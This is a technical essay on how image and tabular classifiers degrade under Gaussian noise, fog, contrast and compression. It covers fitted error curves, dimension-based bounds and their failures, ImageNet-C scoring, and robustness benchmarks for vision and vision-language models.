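All the fits have an R² above 0.99, so each accounts for more than 99% of the variation in its measured curve. This doesn't favor the Gompertz function over others, since a function with four adjustable parameters can closely follow most smooth rising curves. R² also depends mostly on the high part of the curve. At σ = 0 the true multiple is 1 by definition, but the fitted MNIST curve starts at 0.63. The curve for cancer mortality starts at 1.25, if its printed floor of 6 × 10¹⁷ is a misprint for 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

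The doubling points come from these fitted curves. An error in the curves as large as the one at σ = 0 would move the doubling point by about 0.02 for MNIST and about 0.015 for cancer mortality. The doubling points of the two regressions are therefore too close to say with confidence which comes first, but both clearly come before MNIST's.

The runs in which each feature received noise only with probability p test whether the length of the noise, about σ√(pd), is all that matters. If it were, the score would double at the same value of σ√p for every p:

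| p | Breast cancer, σ | Breast cancer, σ√p | MNIST, σ | MNIST, σ√p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.605 | 0.303 | 0.465 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.199 |
| 0.75 | 0.351 | 0.304 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

For breast cancer, the noise length at which the score doubles is almost constant. A linear classifier with its weights spread over many features would behave the same way, because the noise component towards its boundary has standard deviation σ√p. On MNIST, the noise must be about 50% longer to double the score when it falls on only a quarter of the pixels. The error of the fit near zero is too small to explain this difference, so for digits the arrangement of the noise matters as well as its length.

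### The slope bound on real curves

The slope bound from the error-rate section can be tested on these curves. It limits the slope to √(2d · e(1 − e))/σ, and the same proof works for any score between 0 and 1, with the average score in place of e. At σ = 0.3, if we treat the 95% level as the average:

| Data | Features with noise | Score | Measured slope | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 39 |
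| Heart disease | 9 | 0.136 | 0.096 | 4.9 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 5.1 |

The bound holds in all three cases, as it must, but it is 50 to 62 times too high. It correctly ranks MNIST far above the others but reverses the order of heart disease and breast cancer, which are nearly tied. Three datasets are too few to show that √d helps to predict the slope, but they do show that real networks are far from the worst case, in which the error set surrounds each input like a shell.

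Levene and Harris estimated their 95% level from simulated noise on one test set, with no such theorem to support it. The estimate therefore describes that network, those inputs and that noise distribution. It does not include a formula in d or predict the level for a dataset with more features.

### A ranking that ignores the height of the curve

Levene and Harris's index ranks the cancer-mortality regression as the most robust of the five, although the regression's score is the first to double and reaches 94 times its clean value. The ranking results from how they rescale the curves. They subtract the floor from each fitted curve and divide by the distance between floor and ceiling, so every curve runs from 0 to 1 whatever its original height. A curve's index is the share of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 over which it lies below another curve, averaged over the other four.

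At σ = 0.5, the cancer-mortality error is 26 times its clean value, only 11% of the way up to its fitted ceiling of 242. The heart-disease score is 1.5 times its clean value, 37% of the way up to its ceiling of 2.2. By this index, the cancer-mortality regression is more robust because its error is a smaller part of the way to its ceiling. The ceiling of 242 is an extrapolation, since the measured curve ends at 94.

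An index of this kind can show how early a curve approaches its own ceiling, but not how much damage noise does. The doubling point and the absolute score at a stated σ are simpler and measure that damage directly, although the doubling point still depends on the clean score.

### ImageNet-C and its normalised scores

The most widely used severity curves for images come from ImageNet-C, where Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five levels to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four effects of weather and light, and four digital distortions such as pixelation. They saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds slight compression distortion to all of them, including those meant to have only Gaussian noise.

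A classifier's score on each corruption is the sum of its errors over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The division makes corruptions of different difficulty comparable. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average score over all 15 corruptions, so AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so it compares the network's rise in error with AlexNet's.

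The two measures can disagree. Suppose that a reference network's error rises from 40% to 80% under some corruption and a newer network's from 20% to 62%. The newer network scores 78 on the ordinary measure, a clear improvement, and 105 on the relative one, because its error rose by 42 points instead of 40. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in the networks of the time:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
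|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 97 | 75 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 | 68 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 87 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 57 |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, mostly because the clean error fell. Robustness itself seemed to decline slightly, judging by the relative mCE, which measures how much the error rises under corruption.

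Summing the errors over the five levels also hides the curve's shape. A network with errors of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90% has the same sum as one with 26% at every level, although only the second degrades predictably. Testing a bound on the rise in error therefore requires the error at each level.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure stability. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which the image changes slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel. They measure the share of comparisons in which the predicted label changes, comparing neighbouring frames or, for noise, each noisy frame with the clean one. Their published "flip rate" is this share divided by AlexNet's, so it can exceed 100%.

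### Predicting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on many kinds of shifted data well. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) collected 204 ImageNet models and fitted a line relating the two accuracies for the models without special robustness training. The paper defines a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on shifted data above this line, and a training method's relative robustness as the change it makes in accuracy on shifted data.

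A training method needs to raise shifted accuracy above both the line's prediction and the original model's shifted accuracy. Suppose the line predicts 60% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 48% for a model with 70%. A method that lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 70% and reaches 52% on shifted data is 4 points above the line, but it has lost 8 points of shifted accuracy. In 2020, no model in the collection had large gains on both measures.

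Miller and colleagues tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to vision transformers. They plotted clean and shifted accuracy after applying Φ⁻¹ to both, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then lie close to a straight line:

| Clean data | Shifted data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
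| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Training CIFAR-10 models for longer, changing their size or using a smaller training set moved them along the line but not off it. Theoretical bounds that use a distance between the two distributions to limit the change in accuracy allow a wide band around equal accuracy, and they don't imply that models will fall on a line inside that band. Unlike the bounds, the line ranks models well, though it doesn't prove anything about an individual model.

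Gaussian noise, which most of the bounds concern, is the most notable exception among the image corruptions. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that signed distances from a flat boundary, positive on the correct side, are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The clean error is Φ(−m/s), and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes it to Φ(−m/√(s² + σ²)). Φ⁻¹ of the corrupted error is therefore Φ⁻¹ of the clean error times s/√(s² + σ²). This factor depends on s, so models lie on a common line in a plot of the two transformed errors only if they have the same s.

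Take two classifiers with a clean error of 5%. One uses a direction in which the data have a spread of s = 1, and the other a direction with s = 0.1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 raises the first classifier's error to 5.3% and the second's to 23%, a difference that can't be predicted from their clean accuracy. A shift that stretched the data by the same factor in every direction would affect both equally. In their theory, which also uses Gaussian data, Miller and colleagues identify the covariance of the shift, meaning its spread in each direction, as one reason for the weak correlation under Gaussian noise.

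Medical images are a more severe exception. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training had between about 50% and 95% on a new one. Guessing would give 50%, so the worst models did about as well as chance. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, but strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it.

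Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and nuisance features can together make accuracy on clean data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under these conditions. A team that picks the model with the best clean accuracy would then pick one of the worst models for shifted data.

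### Vision models in 2026

Many current image classifiers are small models trained on the output of a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six foundation models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday editing, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the embeddings were generally not robust and that classifiers using them also became less accurate.

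Liu and colleagues also report that their measures of how far an edit moves an image's embedding can predict the edit's effect on accuracy. A developer could therefore use unlabelled images to estimate which edits will reduce accuracy most. These estimates depend on the network's measured behaviour, whereas the dimension bounds would give the same limit for all images of the same size.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It applied 42 corruptions at three severities and counted how many of the 378 combinations of model and corruption fell into each category of harm. A "catastrophic" loss is one of more than 10 percentage points:

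| Severity | MMBench, benign | MMBench, catastrophic | MMMU-Pro, benign | MMMU-Pro, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.5% | 73% | 0% |
| Mid | 48% | 2.4% | 61% | 0.8% |
| High | 25% | 10.1% | 50% | 1.6% |

On both question sets, most corruptions do little harm at low severity. At high severity, one in ten combinations on MMBench loses more than 10 points, while half of the combinations on MMMU-Pro are still benign. The average loss at a given severity would not show how much the corruptions differ.

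Some changes, such as turning an image upside down or inverting its colours, are either applied or not, with no levels of severity. These two changes caused most of the catastrophic losses in that group on MMBench, although they add no noise and remove no information. For Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, 24% of the combinations on MMBench improved accuracy, which matches the earlier observation that mild corruption can correct mistakes as well as cause them.

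*VLM-RobustBench* also divides each loss by a quantity it calls Visual Gain. Because Visual Gain is smaller on MMMU-Pro, the relative losses look larger there, although the table shows fewer large losses in percentage points.

### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4 by the damage visible in a photograph of the retina. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained networks to assign these grades and tested them on photographs from datasets not used in training. They then blurred the photographs, halved their resolution or added sensor noise.

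Their measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each mistake by the square of its size, so confusing grades 0 and 4 costs 16 times as much as confusing neighbouring grades. A drop in kappa therefore can't be converted into a rise in error rate. These are five of the nine methods, averaged over three datasets and three training runs:

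| Method | Clean kappa | Blur | Half resolution | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.648 | −0.053 | −0.059 | −0.065 |
| MixStyle | 0.657 | −0.020 | −0.005 | −0.050 |
| EvidOrd | 0.650 | −0.099 | −0.093 | −0.089 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without consistency training | 0.690 | −0.081 | −0.082 | −0.056 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full method | 0.704 | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.036 |

Three of these methods have almost the same kappa on clean photographs, between 0.648 and 0.657, but under blur their losses differ by a factor of five. All the methods graded the same photographs, so the number of pixels can't explain the difference.

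The full method's losses are small because of consistency training. During training, one copy of the network receives a clean photograph and another receives a degraded version, and the training penalises differences between the two copies' internal representations and between their grades. The degradations are blur, noise and reduced resolution, the same three types as in the test. The result shows that a network can learn to withstand known corruptions with no loss of performance on clean photographs, but the test didn't include unfamiliar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur didn't generalise to others.

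The table reports each degradation at only one strength, so it gives one point on each curve. A loss of 0.004 could lie on a curve that stays flat or on one that rises steeply at slightly higher strengths.

### Text and sound

Speech researchers have long treated ordinary noise as the main problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention test recordings with street noise, background chatter and wind, and noisy speech datasets that date back to 2000. Engineers usually state the strength of such noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which converts directly to the units used here. At 20 decibels the noise vector is a tenth as long as the signal vector, and at 0 decibels they are equally long. Both lengths grow as √d with the number of samples d, so a fixed ratio in decibels corresponds to a fixed σ relative to the typical loudness, regardless of the recording's duration.

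That conversion covers steady hiss, whose samples are close to independent. In chatter and wind, each sample is correlated with the ones just before it, so formulas for independent Gaussian noise don't apply, even at the same ratio.

Text has no natural σ, because words are not numbers to which noise can be added. Severity has to be a count, such as the number of mistyped characters or replaced words, and replacing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. The relation between clean and shifted accuracy extends to text. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work on new test sets for SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, in which accuracy on the new sets was almost perfectly linear in accuracy on the original. The new test sets represent a natural change of data with no scale of severity, so they give a single comparison for each model rather than an error curve.

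### Accuracy limits computed from the data

Some errors come from the data, because two nearly identical inputs can have different labels. In *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026) use this fact to calculate a limit on accuracy without a trained network. For each input, they collect the labels of all other inputs within a chosen distance. They then build an enlarged dataset in which the input appears once with each of those labels.

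The enlarged dataset pairs some inputs with several labels taken from their neighbours, so a classifier that returns one label per input must get some of these pairs wrong. If an input is paired with both "cat" and "dog", the best possible accuracy on that input is 50%. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy on the enlarged dataset lies between 1 − K and 1 − K/2, where K is the average disagreement between labels in the same group. They measure distance between images after a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail.

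| Test data | Range for the best accuracy | A trained network, original data | Same network, enlarged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100–100% | 99.45% | 99.78% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.9–98.4% | 97.06% | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8–91.9% | 91.19% | 79.30% |

The upper limit holds on the enlarged data in each case. It is within 2 points of the trained network's accuracy on EuroSAT and about 13 points above it on CIFAR-10. A network can fall below the range without contradicting the theorem, because the range describes the best possible classifier. The theorem doesn't limit accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where ordinary networks have exceeded 95% for years, so Gottschling and colleagues call comparisons with the original data descriptive.

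The range also depends on the chosen distance, because a larger distance includes more neighbours with different labels and lowers the limit. Where Gottschling and colleagues knew the noise in the inputs, they set the distance to the largest plausible size of that noise. For the image datasets, they chose it with a rule of thumb based on the distances in the data.

Their noise test on MNIST and EuroSAT replaces 20% of the labels with other random labels and leaves the images untouched. The limits fell, and on MNIST they closely matched the observed drop in accuracy. Because this tests label noise, it does not measure an error curve under input corruption. They vary input noise only in an artificial regression with two features.

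Gottschling and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives different labels to two inputs less than τ apart, its local Lipschitz constant is at least 1/τ, because its output must change by a full label within that distance. On ambiguous data, a classifier that fits every training label is therefore unstable near some inputs. The result concerns moves from one input straight towards another, and random noise in high dimensions almost never moves an input that way.

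### Networks trained on heavily corrupted inputs

Corrupting the training images also changes the trained classifier's error curve. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), three image sets with ten classes each. With probability p, it replaced each training pixel with random noise, and it left the labels intact. At p = 0.8, people can barely recognise the training images, but the networks still labelled about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on all three sets.

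When the test images were also corrupted, the most accurate network was the one trained on images with about the same level of corruption. Every network, including those trained on heavy noise, still made the fewest mistakes on clean test images, and its error rose as the test images became more corrupted.

The paper explains the surprising accuracy with an analysis of very wide networks. When nearly all the signal is gone, such a network compares each test image with the average training image of each class and returns the label of the best match. The individual training images are almost useless, but averaging thousands of them recovers a recognisable prototype. The resulting signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

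(1 − p)² · d · N/C,

where N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. The paper tested the dependence on N and d at p = 0.97 by enlarging the MNIST images and varying the size of the training set. The ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to N·d, with a fitted exponent of 1.03.

A higher dimension helps here because each additional pixel adds some signal and the independent noise averages out. The enlarged digits have more pixels that vary together but no new detail, so the gain resembles that from averaging blocks of pixels in a high-resolution photograph.

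The prototype rule also has flat boundaries, because it compares weighted sums of the features. A network that follows the rule closely should therefore have an error curve near that of a linear classifier, which does not depend on d at a fixed σ. The networks start to deviate from the rule when p falls below about 0.9, and their boundaries can curve again when they are trained with less noise.

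## Where the bounds fail

A bound on a classifier's error can be true but vacuous, as many of the earlier ones are at d = 784. It can also rest on an assumption that the data or the corruption violates, in which case the measured error may exceed the bound. Or it can be true and informative but limit a quantity that doesn't matter in practice. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports an example of this third failure, in which an image classifier was trained against worst-case perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Its accuracy is 90.0% on clean images and 84.0% under those perturbations, but 7.6% under an attack that limits the change in each pixel instead. A tight bound on this classifier's error under Euclidean perturbations would be correct but would not show its low accuracy under the per-pixel attack.

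The earlier bounds repeatedly assume that d is the number of features, that corruption resembles independent noise, that corruption does not change the correct label, and that inputs can change by small amounts. Each assumption fails for some common kind of data.

### More pixels, same picture

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether extra pixels alone make a classifier less robust. They start from a theorem about images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class whose probability density is at most U times that of uniformly random pixels, and a classifier that gives this class's label to at most half of all possible images. The share of the class that the classifier mislabels, or would mislabel after some perturbation of length at most ε, is then at least

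1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, take the correct version from the theorem's proof.) For U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%. The formula does not include the dimension d, but an image of random pixels has a typical length of √(d/3), which is 16 for d = 784 and 224 for d = 150,528. A perturbation of length 1 therefore becomes less noticeable as d grows.

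U equals 1 only if the pixels are independent and uniform. In a photograph or a scanned digit, neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal, so U is far larger and may grow with d. Shafahi and colleagues examine this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length ε on a share p of some class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε on the same share.

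This happens because enlargement multiplies the distance between any two digits by b, and a classifier can use the extra distance by averaging each block and passing the result to a classifier of small digits. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least b and divides the scale of independent noise by b. For example, if a linear classifier has m = 1 and an error of 2.3% at σ = 0.5, its counterpart for doubled digits has m = 2 and an error of 0.003% at the same σ, although d is four times as large.

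With ordinary training, classifiers of enlarged digits were much easier to attack than classifiers of the originals. With adversarial training, the curve of attack success against perturbation length was twice as wide at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and its width doubled again at 112 by 112, as the theorem implies for the best possible classifiers. Enlarging the digits therefore had not lowered the robustness that classifiers could attain, although ordinary training failed to reach it.

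Shafahi and colleagues also found that classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 (d = 3072) than on 56 by 56 digits (d = 3136) under both kinds of training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, and hence a smaller U. The comparison rules out d as the cause but doesn't establish that U is, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

### Trained networks at higher resolution

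*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives a possible reason why ordinary training does badly on large images. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in its most harmful direction, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The paper proves that, for many standard architectures with random initial weights, this sum grows as √d, where d is the input dimension, so training starts from a more sensitive network when the images are larger. It also notes that higher resolution ought to help, because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

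Later experiments separate the effect of the number of pixels from that of the image's content. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) trained networks to tell dogs from churches on images 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The networks became more vulnerable as resolution increased, although the estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary, hardly changed. Padding pictures of clothing with plain grey pixels, which carry no information, also made networks more vulnerable. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found a less regular pattern on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Robustness usually fell as image size increased, but for most attacks it was also worse at very small sizes.

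The largest of these tests is by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, at four widths from 64 to 400 pixels. For each network they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to make it mislabel 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. This change shrank as resolution rose. For the best classifier, it would stay the same if higher resolution only duplicated pixels. But a larger photograph also contains finer detail, so the test changes more than the pixel count.

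They also checked whether the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues could explain the trend. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the main directions in which its images vary, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λd). For the seed photographs, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. Since U is at least 1 divided by this volume, the theorem gives no useful bound until the mean squared change reaches about λ/π. This is a typical change per pixel of 0.50 at the lower resolution and 0.96 at the higher, nearly the full range from black to white. The attacks typically needed changes between 0.001 and 0.01.

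The estimates of λ are rough, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to expand a few hundred photographs per class into at least 30,000 altered copies. But λ would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller for the theorem to constrain attacks of the measured size. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry combined with the data or from the architecture of the networks.

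### Replacing d with an effective dimension

The slope bound can be tightened by counting only the directions that affect the label. If the label depends only on k weighted sums of the features, noise in the remaining d − k directions has no effect, and the bound holds with k in place of d. For Levene and Harris's digits at σ = 0.3, k = 20 would lower the bound from 39 to 6.2. That is still about ten times the measured slope of 0.63, and using it would require a proof that the other 764 directions do not affect the network's label.

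In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension of each class region. A class region is the set of inputs to which a network gives a certain label with a probability above some threshold, usually 50%. They used the fact that two flat surfaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. They drew a random flat slice through a training image of another class and searched it for an input that the network would confidently give the target label. If the input space has 3072 dimensions and slices need about 50 before the search succeeds, the class region's effective dimension is about 3072 − 50.

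In tests across many networks and training settings, networks with higher-dimensional class regions kept more of their accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 and did better on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The noise comparison covers only two of the ten classes because the method takes so much computation. Averaging the predictions of several networks does not fit the pattern, since it improves performance but lowers the dimension.

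This dimension can't replace d in the earlier bounds. In a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so the substitution would change √d by about 1% at most. The correlation also has the wrong sign, because a bound that loosens with dimension would allow more error for networks with higher-dimensional regions.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses a different measure and gets a very different number. It estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, and finds that CIFAR-10 networks with better worst-case robustness have lower-dimensional sets. Two estimators give about 250 and 150 for the most robust networks, and about 10 and 24 for natural images. An experiment by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggests that the two correlations may not conflict. In *Linking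 average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, they trained networks whose units responded less selectively to single classes. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17% for one network, while worst-case robustness fell, and the early layers' representations had more dimensions. High dimension may therefore help against random corruption and hurt against attacks, though Leavitt and Morcos measured it inside the network and the other two studies measured it in the input space.

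The dimension of the data is hard to use because it is hard to measure under noise. In *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (2025), Gaussian noise quickly raised the estimated dimension of a set of images above its noise-free value of 25. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025), however, reports that estimates for the CIFAR-10 classes barely changed even when noise made the images hard to identify. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that almost all the leading estimators assume data without noise, and that a larger sample may not correct the resulting errors.

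Networks seem to discard some noise. In the transformer paper, the embeddings that a pretrained network computed from noisy images kept a dimension of 25. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* that, for a simplified model of images, training can recover the dimension of the clean images despite strong background noise. Neither result bounds the error, because embeddings can keep their dimension and still move across a decision boundary.

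Researchers can also use the classifier to choose the dimensions. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained an image generator on MNIST digits, half of which they had blurred and made noisy. The generator builds each image from a long list of internal numbers, many of which control a visible property such as stroke shape or noise. Le Coz and colleagues ranked these numbers by how strongly each affected the classifier's score for the correct label, then plotted accuracy against distance from the centre of the correctly classified digits.

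When the distance used most or all of the numbers, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the distance grew. When it used only about the 100 most influential ones, accuracy fell steadily and faster. This supports the idea that error follows distance only along relevant directions. But the numbers are ranked using the classifier's own gradients, so a different classifier would need a different distance. Le Coz and colleagues offer the distance as a way to find and compare failures, and it works for that on digits, though it doesn't give a limit on the error in advance.

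### Fog, contrast and compression

The error formula Φ(−m/σ) assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Suppose a flickering lamp shifts all 784 pixels by the same random amount, with standard deviation 0.1. Each pixel varies as much as under independent noise with σ = 0.1, and the root-mean-square length of the noise vector is 2.8 in both cases. For a linear classifier with equal weights and m = 1, independent noise almost never causes an error, but the common shift causes one 36% of the time because all 784 changes push in the same direction.

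Real corruptions such as fog also depend on the image. Lower contrast, for example, pulls bright pixels down and dark ones up. Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design on corruptions of this kind. The table gives accuracy:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 | Trained with noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
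| Shot noise, average of five levels | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 78.9% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Training with light noise raised accuracy under shot noise by more than 30 percentage points. Under the most severe contrast change, the same network scored 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. A bound on its error under Gaussian noise could be correct and tight without indicating this low accuracy under contrast changes.

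A change in the noise that people can hardly see can sharply lower a classifier's accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the most severe noise level in ImageNet-C. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly and 10% on the published images, which are compressed as JPEGs. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each, which links the noise in neighbouring pixels. The network had only learned to cope with independent noise. Averaged over the five noise levels, compression cut its accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but cut an ordinary network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%.

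Compression can also change how well a training method seems to work. Under the heaviest fog, the noise-trained ImageNet network was 11.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one on uncompressed images, but 2.5 points less accurate on compressed ones.

### Coarse and fine patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain much of this by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form the fine detail. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, whereas photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse patterns. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter those coarse patterns.

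Yin and colleagues added single waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, keeping the length of the perturbation fixed. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with noise or adversarially did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. In another test, the researchers filtered Gaussian noise to a chosen range of frequencies and rescaled it to length 8. The ordinary network had less than half the error of the other two when only the very lowest frequencies remained, but more error than either when only high frequencies remained. How the classifiers rank can therefore depend on the frequency of the noise even when its length is fixed.

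Frequency alone doesn't explain how well a network handles a corruption. Yin and colleagues made random "fog noise" with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog dropped from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse patterns, because coarse patterns contain most of the information in a photograph.

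This result also limits one way of extending the slope bound to fog. The bound holds for Gaussian noise with any fixed pattern of correlations, because its proof still works if the length of the noise is measured in suitably rescaled coordinates. One could therefore measure the average strength of fog at each frequency and apply the bound to Gaussian noise with the same strengths. The bound would be correct for that noise, but the training experiment shows that such noise is a poor substitute for fog.

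### Training against structured corruption

Training on more varied images has worked better than any change to the bounds. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, even after they removed its brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy rose from 82% to 95% on contrast and from 90% to 95% on fog, and fell only on pixelation. However, the network was less robust than the ordinary one to corruption at some frequencies.

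Training on corrupted inputs improves accuracy on a new corruption more when that corruption resembles those used in training. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply during training and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, but the training set still contained two similar corruptions, speckle and impulse noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

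More recent methods adjust how much a network relies on particular frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, penalise sensitivity to chosen frequencies during training and report better accuracy on robustness tests. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) removes low-frequency components from the images and reports gains of up to 40% under the mildest fog. But the network then comes to depend on fine detail, which blur destroys.

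If the corruption is known in advance, the simplest repair is to train on inputs corrupted in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested this on a system that locates drones in images. The system was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system finds the drone and outlines it accurately. Training on foggy images raised the score by 0.32 in moderate fog but only from 0.022 to 0.093 in heavy fog, and it lowered performance under clear skies by about 9%. Heavy fog may leave too little of the drone visible for any training to help.

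A few corruptions do allow their own bounds. Contrast depends on one setting, so a developer can measure the error at closely spaced values of that setting. Kumar and colleagues' certificates for colour shifts handle a change in three numbers in a similar way. Both approaches need a formula for the corruption, which exists for a contrast change but not for real weather.

### When noise destroys the label

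Heavy noise can make images of different classes impossible to tell apart reliably. For example, suppose a handwritten 3 and an 8 differ in ten pixels, each black in one image and white in the other, so the images are √10 = 3.16 apart. If we pick one at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, the best possible rule for telling which it was is to choose the nearer original. The rule's boundary is flat and halfway between the two images, 1.58 from each, so its error is Φ(−1.58/σ), which is 0.08% at σ = 0.5, 5.7% at σ = 1 and 21% at σ = 2.

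No classifier can do better, even one that has memorised both images. In general, two equally likely inputs a distance D apart have an unavoidable error of Φ(−D/(2σ)). A corrupted error of 21% at σ = 2 would then come from the noise, and more training would not reduce it. Any correct upper bound must be at least this high, which gives a quick check on claims of very low error under heavy noise.

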